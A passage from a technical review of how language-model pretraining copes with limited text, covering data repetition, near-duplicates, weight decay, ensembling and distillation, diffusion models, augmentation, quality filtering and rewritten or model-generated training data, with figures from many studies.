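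Chudnovsky and colleagues point out that the 2022 study trained every model on the same number of tokens, which left the large ones undertrained and the small ones heavily over-trained. They repeated the experiment with models of 34 to 344 million parameters and a range of ratios around 20 tokens per parameter. Again, 10 percent of the tokens came from a repeated subset, which ranged from many documents that each appeared a few times to very few documents that appeared thousands of times.

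The highest loss was 1 to 4 percent above that of a run without repetition. Because loss falls slowly with compute, this small difference corresponds to a lot of compute. In the worst case, the 344-million-parameter model did only as well as a run without repetition that used 67 percent as much compute. If the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing, about 10 percent of the compute would have been wasted, so repetition must also have made the other 90 percent of the text less useful. The 67 percent figure comes from a curve fitted to six runs, so it is less certain than the existence of a peak in loss.

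A document that appears only a few times gets little extra weight. At the other extreme, the model can memorize a tiny repeated subset without using much of its capacity. Loss peaks between these extremes, where the subset is large enough to take up a good part of the model's capacity and appears often enough for the model to memorize it. The regression of Chudnovsky and colleagues shows a similar peak, so the effect is not specific to language models.

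The damage from repetition peaked at fewer appearances in larger models. The peak came at about 1,400 appearances of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and about 155 appearances of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. Extending the fitted trend to 10 billion parameters would put the peak at about six appearances. At about 60 billion, the peak would fall at a single appearance, which is no repetition, so the trend has to change before then. Larger models may be vulnerable to much lighter duplication than these experiments used, but the trend cannot show how much damage it would do.

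Light repetition raised loss only slightly in the experiments of Chai and Xiong. They trained models of 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, drawing half of the tokens from a repeated subset. When the subset appeared twice, the excess loss was at most about 0.004 bits per byte. When it appeared eight times, the excess loss on web text was 0.032 for the smallest model and 0.022 for the largest. Larger models did slightly better here because the amount of training text grew with model size.

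### Near-duplicates

A model can learn the same thing from two different documents. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered or translated 1,000 web documents and calculated how training on each version would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, the change depended mostly on surface features, such as language or capitalization. In more capable models, a document and its translation moved the parameters in much more similar directions than two unrelated documents did.

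They turn this into a formula for the number of documents that count as independent. Suppose a model trains on n documents that express K different meanings, and ρ measures how similar the changes from two versions of the same meaning are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective number is then

n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1) / K).

For 1 billion documents with 100 million meanings, this gives 909 million if ρ is 0.01, 500 million if it is 0.1, and 167 million if it is 0.5. A corpus can therefore become effectively smaller as models improve. If this holds at large scale, the number of unique tokens, U, overstates how much new material a frontier developer has.

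Larger corpora also contain more near-duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues compared 190 million documents from a deduplicated web collection. In samples larger than about 10 million documents, the similarity between a typical document and its closest match rose much faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a collection written entirely by language models, this faster rise began at about 1 million documents.

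The effect on training is less certain, because models small enough for the experiments barely recognise near-duplicates. The experiments instead used exact copies, drawing documents repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. The models ranged from 34 to 344 million parameters. When the pool was limited, those near the bottom of that range followed the normal scaling trend, while larger ones fell increasingly behind it. A forecast of a large model's loss based on small runs would therefore have been too low. Exact copies are the worst case, though, because a translation can teach a model how two languages correspond, unlike a second copy of the original.

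### Order, source and sparsity

How much repetition raises loss depends on when the repeats occur, as well as on the number of parameters, tokens and epochs. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same 1 billion tokens for the same number of epochs but changed the order. When a model saw each block of text many times in a row before moving on, its loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when a full epoch separated the repeats. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

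Repeating blocks in a row also almost closed the gap between training loss and held-out loss. For a 511-million-parameter model trained for eight epochs, the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte while held-out loss rose. A small gap therefore does not by itself show that a model has avoided damage from repetition.

Spreading the repeats over more text helps a little. In one setup, half of the training tokens came from text the model saw twice. In another, a third came from text it saw four times. Both had the same number of repeated tokens, not counting the first time each text appeared, but the loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher in the second.

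The source of the text matters more. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens from each. All seven models improved for at least four epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on GitHub code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. The result for code is unwelcome for developers because good code is scarce. Repetition generally did more harm on sources with a more predictable mix of tokens. Stricter filtering of web pages made less difference. Lovelace and colleagues found that P was only 5 percent lower on an educational subset of their web text.

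Changing how the tokenizer splits the text on each pass also reduced the damage from heavy repetition. It lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per byte after 16 epochs but raised it slightly after four or fewer.

These experiments used dense models. Chai and Xiong, citing *When Data Is Scarce* by Wu and colleagues, list sparsity as another factor that matters when text is limited. A sparse network uses only some of its possible connections.

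### Extrapolating to frontier models

All these models are far smaller than frontier models such as Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. The largest model that Lovelace and colleagues trained had 5 billion, and the largest in the other three studies had 2 billion.

The available formulas give very different results when extended that far. If a developer used ten times the compute of a Llama 3-sized run and only enlarged the model, the result would be a dense model with 4 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion unique tokens. Under the simple penalty law of Lovelace and colleagues, a second epoch would lower the data term by 0.003 nats but add a penalty of 0.006, so the developer should not repeat the text. Chai and Xiong summarize their results for 1 billion unique tokens with a best epoch count of 4.5 × (U / N)^0.51. If only the ratio of unique tokens to parameters matters, the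 same model should train for about nine epochs, which would use about 90 times the compute of the original run.

The experiments with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter support the second answer. The penalty law implies that the best number of epochs should have fallen by about 70 percent as models grew from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, but on web text it hardly changed. But those experiments used at most about 3 billion unique tokens, one five-thousandth of the text in this example.

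## Training methods that extract more from the same text

Premise 4 is that no other use of compute replaces new text well enough. The harm from repeating text depends on how developers train their models. Lovelace and colleagues cut the penalty from repetition by about 70 percent with stronger weight decay alone. Kim and colleagues asked how much such changes can help when compute is unlimited. They tuned several training methods on 200 million tokens of web text and compared the lowest loss each could reach.

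The baseline follows common practice, using a weight decay of 0.1 and tuning the number of epochs and the learning rate for each model size. Its lowest loss was 3.75 nats, from a 600-million-parameter model trained for four epochs.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. For the 300-million-parameter model, the best settings were a peak learning rate of 0.003 and a weight decay of 1.6, so the weights shrink by up to 0.48 percent per step. One pass over the text takes about 800 steps. At the peak learning rate, about 2 percent of the adjustment from one passage would remain when that passage came up again, compared with 79 percent at a weight decay of 0.1. Details found in only one passage therefore fade before it repeats, but common patterns survive because nearly every step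 reinforces them.

The best weight decay rose with model size, from 0.8 at 150 million parameters to 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, at 600 million and 1.4 billion. Kim and colleagues found these values by changing one setting at a time until no single change lowered the loss. Loss fell steadily with model size when they tuned each size separately, following the curve that levels off at 3.43 nats, but not when they reused the smallest model's weight decay for the larger ones.

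With strong weight decay, the loss also falls slowly for most of the run, then drops quickly near the end, when the learning rate is low. A developer who compared runs halfway through would probably choose the wrong one.

### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues got below 3.43 by ensembling, which means training several models separately and combining their predictions. The models differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. For each token, the program averages the logarithms of the models' probabilities and converts the average back to a probability. It then rescales these probabilities to add up to one.

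Suppose one model gives "all" a probability of 0.8 and "the" 0.2, and another gives the reverse. The ensemble gives each 0.5. Whichever token comes next, the ensemble's loss is 0.69 nats, while the two models' losses average 0.92. An ensemble combined in this way never does worse than its members' average, and it gains more when they disagree more.

With models of 300 million parameters, the loss fell towards 3.34 as the ensemble gained members. Three members were enough to beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The best settings for an ensemble differed from those for a single model. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay made it overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27.

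Kim and colleagues cite a theory that could explain this. A text often has several features that are each enough to predict what follows. A single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones by chance. Training the models separately seems to matter, because ten models trained jointly as one network beat a single model by only 0.02 nats. Mixture-of-experts models are also trained jointly, so they may not get the same benefit.

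### From measured losses to a limit

Increasing both the size and the number of ensemble members gives the lowest estimate, 3.17 nats. Nobody has trained such an ensemble, so Kim and colleagues extrapolated from ensembles of up to five members at four model sizes. For each size, they fitted a power law with a floor to the loss as a function of the number of members. They then fitted another power law to the four floors as a function of model size, and used its floor as the estimate.

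They expressed the improvement as the amount of text the baseline would need to reach the same loss. To estimate that amount, they repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the baseline's best losses. The last column of the table applies the log₂ rule, with compute growing fourfold a year.

| Method | Multiplier, largest model or ensemble trained | Multiplier, extrapolated limit | Time gained |
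|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weight decay | 2.09 | 2.29 | 1.1 to 1.2 years |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembling | 3.75 | 5.17 | 1.9 to 2.4 years |

The baseline already repeats its text, so these gains add to those from ordinary repetition. The 3.75-fold gain comes from an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models. It does not require extrapolating to larger ensembles, but it relies on the baseline's data curve.

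The extrapolated figure is less certain. Each power law in model size fits three constants to only four points. In a check with three random seeds, the estimated limits for single models varied by at most 0.02 nats. An error of that size in the 3.17 estimate would put the multiplier between about 4.7 and 5.4. The check does not test whether the power law holds for much larger models.

Besides reaching a lower loss, the best ensemble beat the best baseline model by 9 percent on average across three tests of science questions and everyday reasoning. Kim and colleagues ran these tests only after choosing their methods by loss, so they could not have tuned the methods to the tests.

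They report a larger multiplier, 17.5, for further training of an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion averaged 39.2 percent. But the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings, and better settings might have raised its score too. Using smaller batches and repeating the data raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

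### Does the multiplier grow with the corpus?

If the multiplier does not grow with the corpus, these methods only postpone a stall. To find out, Kim and colleagues fitted the best loss of each method to

L = E + A / U^α.

If the baseline and a better method have the same E and α but different constants A₁ and A₂, the baseline needs k times as much text to match the better method, where

A₁ / (kU)^α = A₂ / U^α, so k = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/α).

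U cancels out, so k is the same for every corpus. The fitted exponents for the baseline, tuned weight decay and ensembles were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the fitted values of E were between 1.89 and 1.96. The multiplier for ensembles was above five at all four corpus sizes. The methods therefore seem to make each token more useful without changing how quickly loss falls as text is added.

On this reading, the better methods weaken premise 4 only in the short run. On 200 million tokens, they close about a third of the gap between the baseline's loss and E. Closing the remaining 1.25 nats would require more text or a different method.

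The evidence for a constant multiplier covers only an eightfold range of data, up to 1.6 billion tokens. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 9,400 times as many, so even a small difference between the two methods' exponents would matter. If one exponent were 0.23 and the other 0.24, the multiplier of 5.17 at 200 million tokens would become about 3 or 8 at 15 trillion, depending on which method had the higher exponent. The time gained would then be 1.7 or 3.1 years.

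The uncertainty in E is worse. With equal exponents and a shared E, the predicted losses of the baseline and the ensembles differ by only about 0.04 nats at 15 trillion tokens. The fitted values of E differ by up to 0.07, so the curves cannot show that any advantage would remain at that scale. The exponents also depend on the formula used for the fit. The SoftQ law, which Xu and colleagues fitted to similarly tuned models, has a data exponent of 0.125 and an E of 0.31.

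### Compressing an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute needed through distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from text generated by trained models (the teachers). An ensemble of eight teachers with 300 million parameters each had a loss of 3.32. A student of the same size as each teacher trained for 16 epochs on the real text, mixed with nine times as many generated tokens. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained without teachers, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain.

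A distilled model takes little compute to run but a lot to train. Each of the eight teachers trained for 32 epochs, and the student processed as many tokens as 160 epochs of the real text. Training all nine models took about 26 times as much compute as training the best single model, not counting the compute used to generate text.

Distillation helped even when the teacher was a single model the same size as the student, which is called self-distillation. A teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.43, as low as the estimated limit for single models of unlimited size. That teacher's settings had been chosen for an ensemble, but a teacher tuned to do well alone produced a student with nearly the same loss, 3.44.

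A student can outdo a teacher of the same size, even though the generated text contains no new information about the language, because the teacher did not extract everything from the original text. According to the theory that explains ensembling, a student with a fresh random start learns some features that its teacher missed and picks up the teacher's features from the generated text. The student still needs the real text, since one trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, well above its teacher's.

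### Compute and training time

Kim and colleagues asked what unlimited compute could achieve, so their work doesn't show whether ensembling is worthwhile on a limited budget. A later paper by Baron, Berman and colleagues, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), suggests that it is. They trained models on 100 million tokens of web text and fitted a scaling law that includes the number of ensemble members. With fixed training settings and no ensembling, predicted loss reached a minimum of 3.35 nats at 10^19 FLOP and rose with more compute. With their method, loss was 3.27 nats at that budget and below 3.20 at ten times as much compute.

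Baron and colleagues also replaced the search for settings at each model size with a formula fitted to small runs. This matters for large models because a developer cannot afford to train a frontier model dozens of times to find the right weight decay. In the formula, doubling the model size raises the recommended weight decay by 32 percent, doubling the number of epochs raises it by 58 percent, and doubling the amount of text lowers it by 45 percent. They tested the formula at up to 12 times the compute of the runs used to fit it, but applying it to a frontier model would require a much larger extrapolation.

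Smaller batches can also limit overfitting. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 billion unique tokens, retuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. Reducing the batch from 512 to 64 sequences lowered the best loss from 3.12 to 2.98 nats and raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Updates based on fewer passages are noisier, which probably makes it harder for the model to memorize. Cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass and changing how the model handles its embeddings lowered the loss to 2.95 and raised the best number of epochs to 32.

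A developer can spread a large batch over many chips, but small batches require many updates, and each update has to wait for the one before, so training takes a long time however many chips are available. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion unique tokens would need more than 20 years to approach its lowest loss. A developer with a deadline has to use larger batches and give up some of the gain.

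### Diffusion language models

A more radical option is to change what the model predicts. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one. For each passage, the training program picks a random share between 0 and 100 percent and hides about that share of the tokens. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

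Masked training hides different tokens each time a passage repeats, so the model rarely gets exactly the same prediction problem twice. A passage of L tokens can be masked in 2^L ways, whereas an ordinary language model always predicts each token from the ones before it. The model learns much the same thing from many of the masked versions, but the variety makes the passage harder to memorize.

For *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model trained for 50 epochs and the best diffusion model for 500. For diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs. The researchers also fitted the repetition law of Muennighoff and colleagues, in which a constant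 k sets how quickly repeated text loses value. They estimated k at about 500 for diffusion models and about 15 for ordinary models.

Taken literally, this means that repeating a corpus could be worth as much to a diffusion model as training on about 500 times as much fresh text. Some of that benefit comes from catching up with ordinary models, because the baseline is a diffusion model trained on fresh text, and diffusion models learn slowly from a single pass. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* estimates that, with the same compute, diffusion models need two to five times as many tokens as ordinary models for compute-optimal training.

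In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model of the same size trained on 1.5 billion. They conclude from this that diffusion extracts more than three times as much from the same text, which would gain about 1.6 years. After 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens, a diffusion model scored 56 percent on HellaSwag, against 41 percent for the ordinary model.

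Their largest experiment used 10 billion unique tokens, mostly Python code, which is six times as many as in Kim and colleagues' largest corpus. They trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on this data for about 150 epochs. On two programming tests the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one early in training, but on two others it did so only near the end.

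Diffusion models do eventually overfit, and larger ones overfit sooner. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* extrapolates that a model with 10 billion parameters could train on 1 trillion unique tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss rose. That would take 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training compute as ordinary ones to reach their best performance. Diffusion models also need at least 16 times as much compute to generate text when they take one step per token.

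Held-out loss can be a misleading sign of a stall, because it can rise well before a model's abilities decline. Ni and colleagues trained an ordinary model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens and kept testing it after its loss had begun to rise. The model became less confident in the right answers to multiple-choice questions, but its confidence in the wrong answers fell more, so its accuracy kept improving. Kim and colleagues also found that benchmark scores began to worsen only after about twice as many epochs as the loss did.

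### Diffusion against a well-tuned ordinary model

Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, as did Ni and colleagues in their test on code. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the stronger weight decay that suits ordinary models. The table gives their losses in nats for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
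|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's measured loss was 0.28 nats lower than the ordinary model's. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model's was 0.06 nats lower. This doesn't prove that the ordinary model was better, because the measured loss of a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss. The diffusion model also used a weight decay tuned for ordinary models. Results at 140 and 664 million parameters were similarly close, so most of the advantage reported in 2025 seems to have come from a weak baseline. Nobody has repeated the test on 10 billion tokens of code with strong weight decay.

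Random masking may be useful even without the rest of the diffusion method. Ni and colleagues hid some of an ordinary model's input tokens, which helped but did not close the gap with diffusion models. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), a model that received a diffusion model's masked input but trained with the ordinary loss did almost exactly as well as the full diffusion model. The results may differ because Ni and colleagues hid a constant share of the tokens in each run, while diffusion training varies the share from passage to passage.

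Xu and colleagues tested whether masking adds anything to strong weight decay. Their method trains an ordinary model on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and adds the two losses:

loss = loss on the intact passage + λ × loss on the masked passage.

The constant λ sets the weight of the masked version. The finished model works like any other, but each training step takes about twice as much compute. On 100 million tokens of web text, masking lowered the loss of every model trained, by about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. It also helped on code, even though the settings were tuned only on web text.

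By one estimate, masking helps as much as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text, which would postpone a shortage by about four or five months. The evidence that it improves scores on tests of ability is weak. The largest gain was ten percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the model without masking had scored 45 percent, worse than random guessing.

### Other ways to vary the text

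Masking is one form of data augmentation, which alters training examples so that the model does not see the same ones repeatedly. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several forms by training a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million unique tokens. The table gives each run's lowest held-out loss and the epoch when it occurred.

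| Change to the training examples | Lowest loss (nats) | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15 percent of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15 percent of tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, usually the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5 percent, reverse half and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement worked better than hiding tokens, perhaps because the model has to work out which tokens are wrong. Combining methods could make results worse. Replacing 15 percent of tokens while predicting further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, hardly better than no augmentation, because the replacements damaged the nearby context that the longer predictions relied on. Cutting the replacement rate to 5 percent and adding reversed passages gave the best result.

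Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the usual strength, so part of their 0.21-nat gain may come from fixing overfitting that stronger weight decay would also have prevented. Other experiments also suggest that such methods reduce the need for strong weight decay. Kim and colleagues found that students trained partly on generated text did best with a weight decay of just 0.1. With Min's best batch size, a weight decay of 0.3 was enough. Because the methods' effects partly overlap, a developer can't estimate their combined gain by multiplying their separate gains.

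## Adding weaker or model-written text

Better training methods get more out of a fixed body of text. A developer can also add to that text, using either documents that quality filters had rejected or documents written by a model. Premise 4 would fail if either source were nearly as good as fresh human text and could keep growing with compute.

### When a weaker document beats another repeat

Developers throw away most of the web text they collect. That makes sense while good text is plentiful, but a model learns less from good text each time it is repeated. After enough repeats, training on a new document of lower quality reduces the loss more than training on a better one again.

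Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, put this into a formula. After n training examples, the error above its floor is proportional to n^−b, where b measures how useful the data is. They assume that b halves after every τ passes, so on pass k it has fallen to

b × (1/2)^((k−1)/τ).

The next example lowers the error in proportion to the current value of b, so a developer should always train on the pool with the higher b.

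In their data, b was 0.18 for the best tenth and 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. Suppose both have a half-life of four passes. The best tenth is then worth 0.18 on the first pass, 0.151 on the second, 0.127 on the third, 0.107 on the fourth and 0.090 on the fifth. A developer who can afford four passes over a tenth of the data should spend them all on the best tenth. One who can afford ten should make seven passes over the best tenth and three over the weaker one. (The example ignores the two tenths in between and any interaction between pools.)

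Goyal and colleagues trained models to match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. Keeping the top 10 percent of pairs worked best for runs of up to about 100 million examples, the top 20 percent for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent for longer runs. One popular filter that kept a tenth of the pairs did worse than no filter after about 35 passes. These numbers don't carry over to language models, because an image-caption model compares each pair with many others and so learns something new when a pair is repeated.

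In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in language models. They mixed a repeated set of high-quality web documents with ordinary web text and varied how strict the quality filter was. The top 5 percent gave the lowest loss at first, but the top 10 percent overtook it after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 nats with the top 10 percent and 2.80 with the top 1 percent, which contained only 26 million tokens. The looser filter did better even though they measured loss on the text used to train the quality filter, a test that favoured strict filtering.

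### How much the rejected text adds

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, estimated how quickly quality falls off. The team, mostly at ByteDance, sorted web text into six quality bands and trained 27 models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on different mixtures of them. Their law adds up the information a model gains from each band:

information = sum of f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

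M is the number of unique tokens used from the band, R the number of passes over them, K the total number of training tokens and f the band's information density. The constant λ rises with model size, so larger models use up a text in fewer passes. Loss then falls as a power of the total. For models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens, the law predicted loss with an average error of 0.15 percent.

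The fitted density drops by 60 percent from each band to the next. The table applies the law to a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens of source text. Liu and colleagues calculated the shares in each mixture, and these determine the number of passes.

| Training tokens | Top 5 percent of the text | Next 15 percent | Next 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 55% of training, 7 passes | 44%, 1.8 passes | under 1% |
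| 500 billion | 50%, 10 passes | 49%, 3.3 passes | under 1% |
| 1 trillion | 40%, 16 passes | 39%, 5 passes | 21%, 2.1 passes |

Even at 1 trillion tokens, the mixture recommended under the law uses almost none of the bottom 60 percent of the text and includes the best 5 percent 16 times. Liu and colleagues tested one recommended mixture on a 2.5-billion-parameter model, and it beat the preset mixtures they compared it with.

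The densities also give a rough estimate of the gain from looser filtering. If a developer moved from the best 20 percent of the web to the best 40 percent, usable tokens would double, but the information in them would rise by only 29 percent. If we treat information as effective data, the log₂ rule puts the gain at about four months, compared with a year if the added text were equally good. Using the whole web would gain between six and seven months. These densities come from scores on five question-answering tests, which probably undervalue text that looks nothing like a textbook.

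### Code as a substitute for prose

In a 2023 study, Muennighoff and colleagues tested Python code as another source of text. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replacing part of the web text with code. Average scores on language tasks held steady until code made up half of the training data, then fell quickly. Scores on two tasks, turning structured data into sentences and answering questions about short stories, rose as soon as the mixture contained any code.

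They also compared filters. Keeping the quarter of documents that another language model predicted best improved the scores, while removing near-duplicates did not. They recommended filtering only noisy collections, and otherwise adding code first and then repeating the data. Doubling a corpus by adding code and training on it for four epochs gives eight times as many tokens, which they expected to work about as well as eight times as much unique text.

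Under the log₂ rule, a factor of eight corresponds to three years, two of which come from the four epochs. The remaining year requires as much code as prose. Finding that much code was easy for 42 billion tokens but would be much harder for a corpus of tens of trillions, because good code is also scarce.

### Mixing a scarce source with a plentiful one

A developer who wants a model to know German law or organic chemistry runs out of suitable text long before the web runs out. Sedova and colleagues studied this case in more than 2,000 runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They mixed a limited amount of German, French, Swahili, mathematics or other specialised text with web text that never repeated. If a share h of the D training tokens comes from a scarce source with U unique tokens, the model makes

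R = h × D / U

passes over that source.

Loss on the scarce source was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share of German in the training mix was 9.5 percent for the smallest model and 1.9 percent for one with 539 million parameters. At about 100 training tokens per parameter, both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German. The fresh English text seems to slow memorization. Larger models overfitted the German sooner but still reached a lower loss.

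This is consistent with the four-epoch result, which compares repeated text with fresh text. One billion tokens of fresh German text would still have been far better than 20 passes over 50 million tokens.

Sedova and colleagues' scaling law counts fresh web tokens in full, discounts repeated ones as Muennighoff and colleagues do, and adds a penalty that grows with h. They used the law to choose mixtures and compared these with the best mixture they had found by trial. Mixtures chosen with the law typically wasted 26 percent of the training tokens, compared with 88 percent for a law that ignored repetition.

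Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found lower numbers in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. They held training tokens per parameter constant at more than 100 and made one to seven passes over a single specialised source, filling the rest of the run with fresh web text. The best number of passes was five to six for mathematics, four to five for code, and three to four for Wikipedia and for medical text. It rose slightly with model size and hardly changed when the unique specialised text grew from 2.5% to 10% of all training tokens.

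The amount of scarce text made so little difference that it probably doesn't explain why Sedova and colleagues could repeat theirs so many more times. Training settings might explain it, since Li and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate earlier in the run reduced the number of passes a model could make before its loss rose.

They also found that sources with a lower loss, such as mathematics, could be repeated more often. In their theory, such text contains less noise to memorize. Chai and Xiong had found roughly the opposite, but they trained on one source at a time. A developer therefore has to measure the best number of passes for each source. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), the developers of OLMo 3 capped repetition at four to seven passes for each kind of text.

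All these recipes depend on a plentiful second source of text. They help a developer who is short of text in mathematics or Swahili, but they give no reason to think that a model could benefit from 20 passes over the whole web, because there would be no fresh text left to mix in.

### Rewriting documents and writing new ones

A model can generate training text in two main ways. It can rewrite an existing document, for example as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers, so the facts come from the original. It can also write a new document from a topic or an outline, so the facts have to come from the model.

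Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, did much to establish rewriting as a way to produce training data. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase passages of up to 300 tokens from the C4 web collection, then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal parts original and rewritten text. Each run lasted 300 billion tokens, so runs that used only web text had to repeat it.

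| Training text | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| 85 billion tokens of web text, about 3.5 passes | 47.4 |
| 170 billion tokens of web text, about 1.8 passes | 47.3 |
| 85 billion tokens of web text and paraphrases | 49.4 |

Doubling the amount of real text did not raise the score, so the two-point gain from paraphrases is unlikely to come from having more text. Maini and colleagues attribute the gain to cleaner writing and to styles closer to those of the tests. One test, on avoiding common misconceptions, accounted for 40 percent of the gain. The models trained partly on paraphrases did slightly worse on held-out C4 text.

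*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared web text rewritten by models with text newly generated by models in more than 1,000 runs, using models of up to 3 billion parameters. The baseline was fresh web text, so the results don't show how generated text compares with repeating old text. Training only on rewritten text was no better than training on web text. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth as much training. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 percent.

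A model trained only on newly written textbooks had a much higher loss than one trained on web text. Mixtures of the two did best with a small share of textbooks, often below 5 percent in smaller runs. Microsoft's Phi models use a lot of such text. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers say it improves reasoning but concede that it gives a model less factual grounding.

If the five- to tenfold saving is counted as a gain in effective data, it would be worth 2.3 to 3.3 years. However, the study used unfiltered web text, so the rewriting model also acted as a filter. Developers who already filter their data carefully therefore have less to gain.

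### Rewriting against repetition

A developer with a fixed corpus can train on the old text again or on a new version of it. Moonshot compared these options in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, using an early version of the model and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8 percent of the questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 percent after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.9 percent after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewriting the text once, and varying the wording further added only 1.5 points. Moonshot rewrote each of its large factual collections at most twice.

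Qin and colleagues measured both strategies with a common law. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters, either repeating a corpus or adding up to 16 paraphrases of each document, written by a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With either strategy, the extra effective data levels off at a multiple of the original corpus:

ceiling = K × (D / N)^ρ × N^σ

Here, D is the amount of fresh text, and K, ρ and σ are fitted separately for each strategy. Both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as text per parameter increases. The exponents for paraphrasing are about three times as large in magnitude as those for repetition. The table gives the ceilings calculated from the fitted constants at 20 tokens per parameter.

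| Model size | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 times the corpus | 35 times |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing was clearly better only below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above 190 million. Qin and colleagues concluded by extrapolation that paraphrasing stops helping at around 7 billion parameters. The same extrapolation implies that for a model like Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters and is 675 times as large as any they trained, endless repetition would help only as much as enlarging the corpus by a fifth.

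Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, dispute the conclusion about paraphrasing. Starting from 5 billion tokens of educational web text, they trained target models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each target, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over the same text, then used just 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model to teach it to follow rewriting instructions. The rewriter turned the corpus into tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations and lists of questions and answers.

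They also counted the rewriting as part of the developer's compute. If the rewriter is the same size as the model being trained, each rewritten token takes 2N operations to read the original and 2N to write the new version, on top of the usual 6N for training. A rewritten token therefore takes two thirds more compute than a repeated one.

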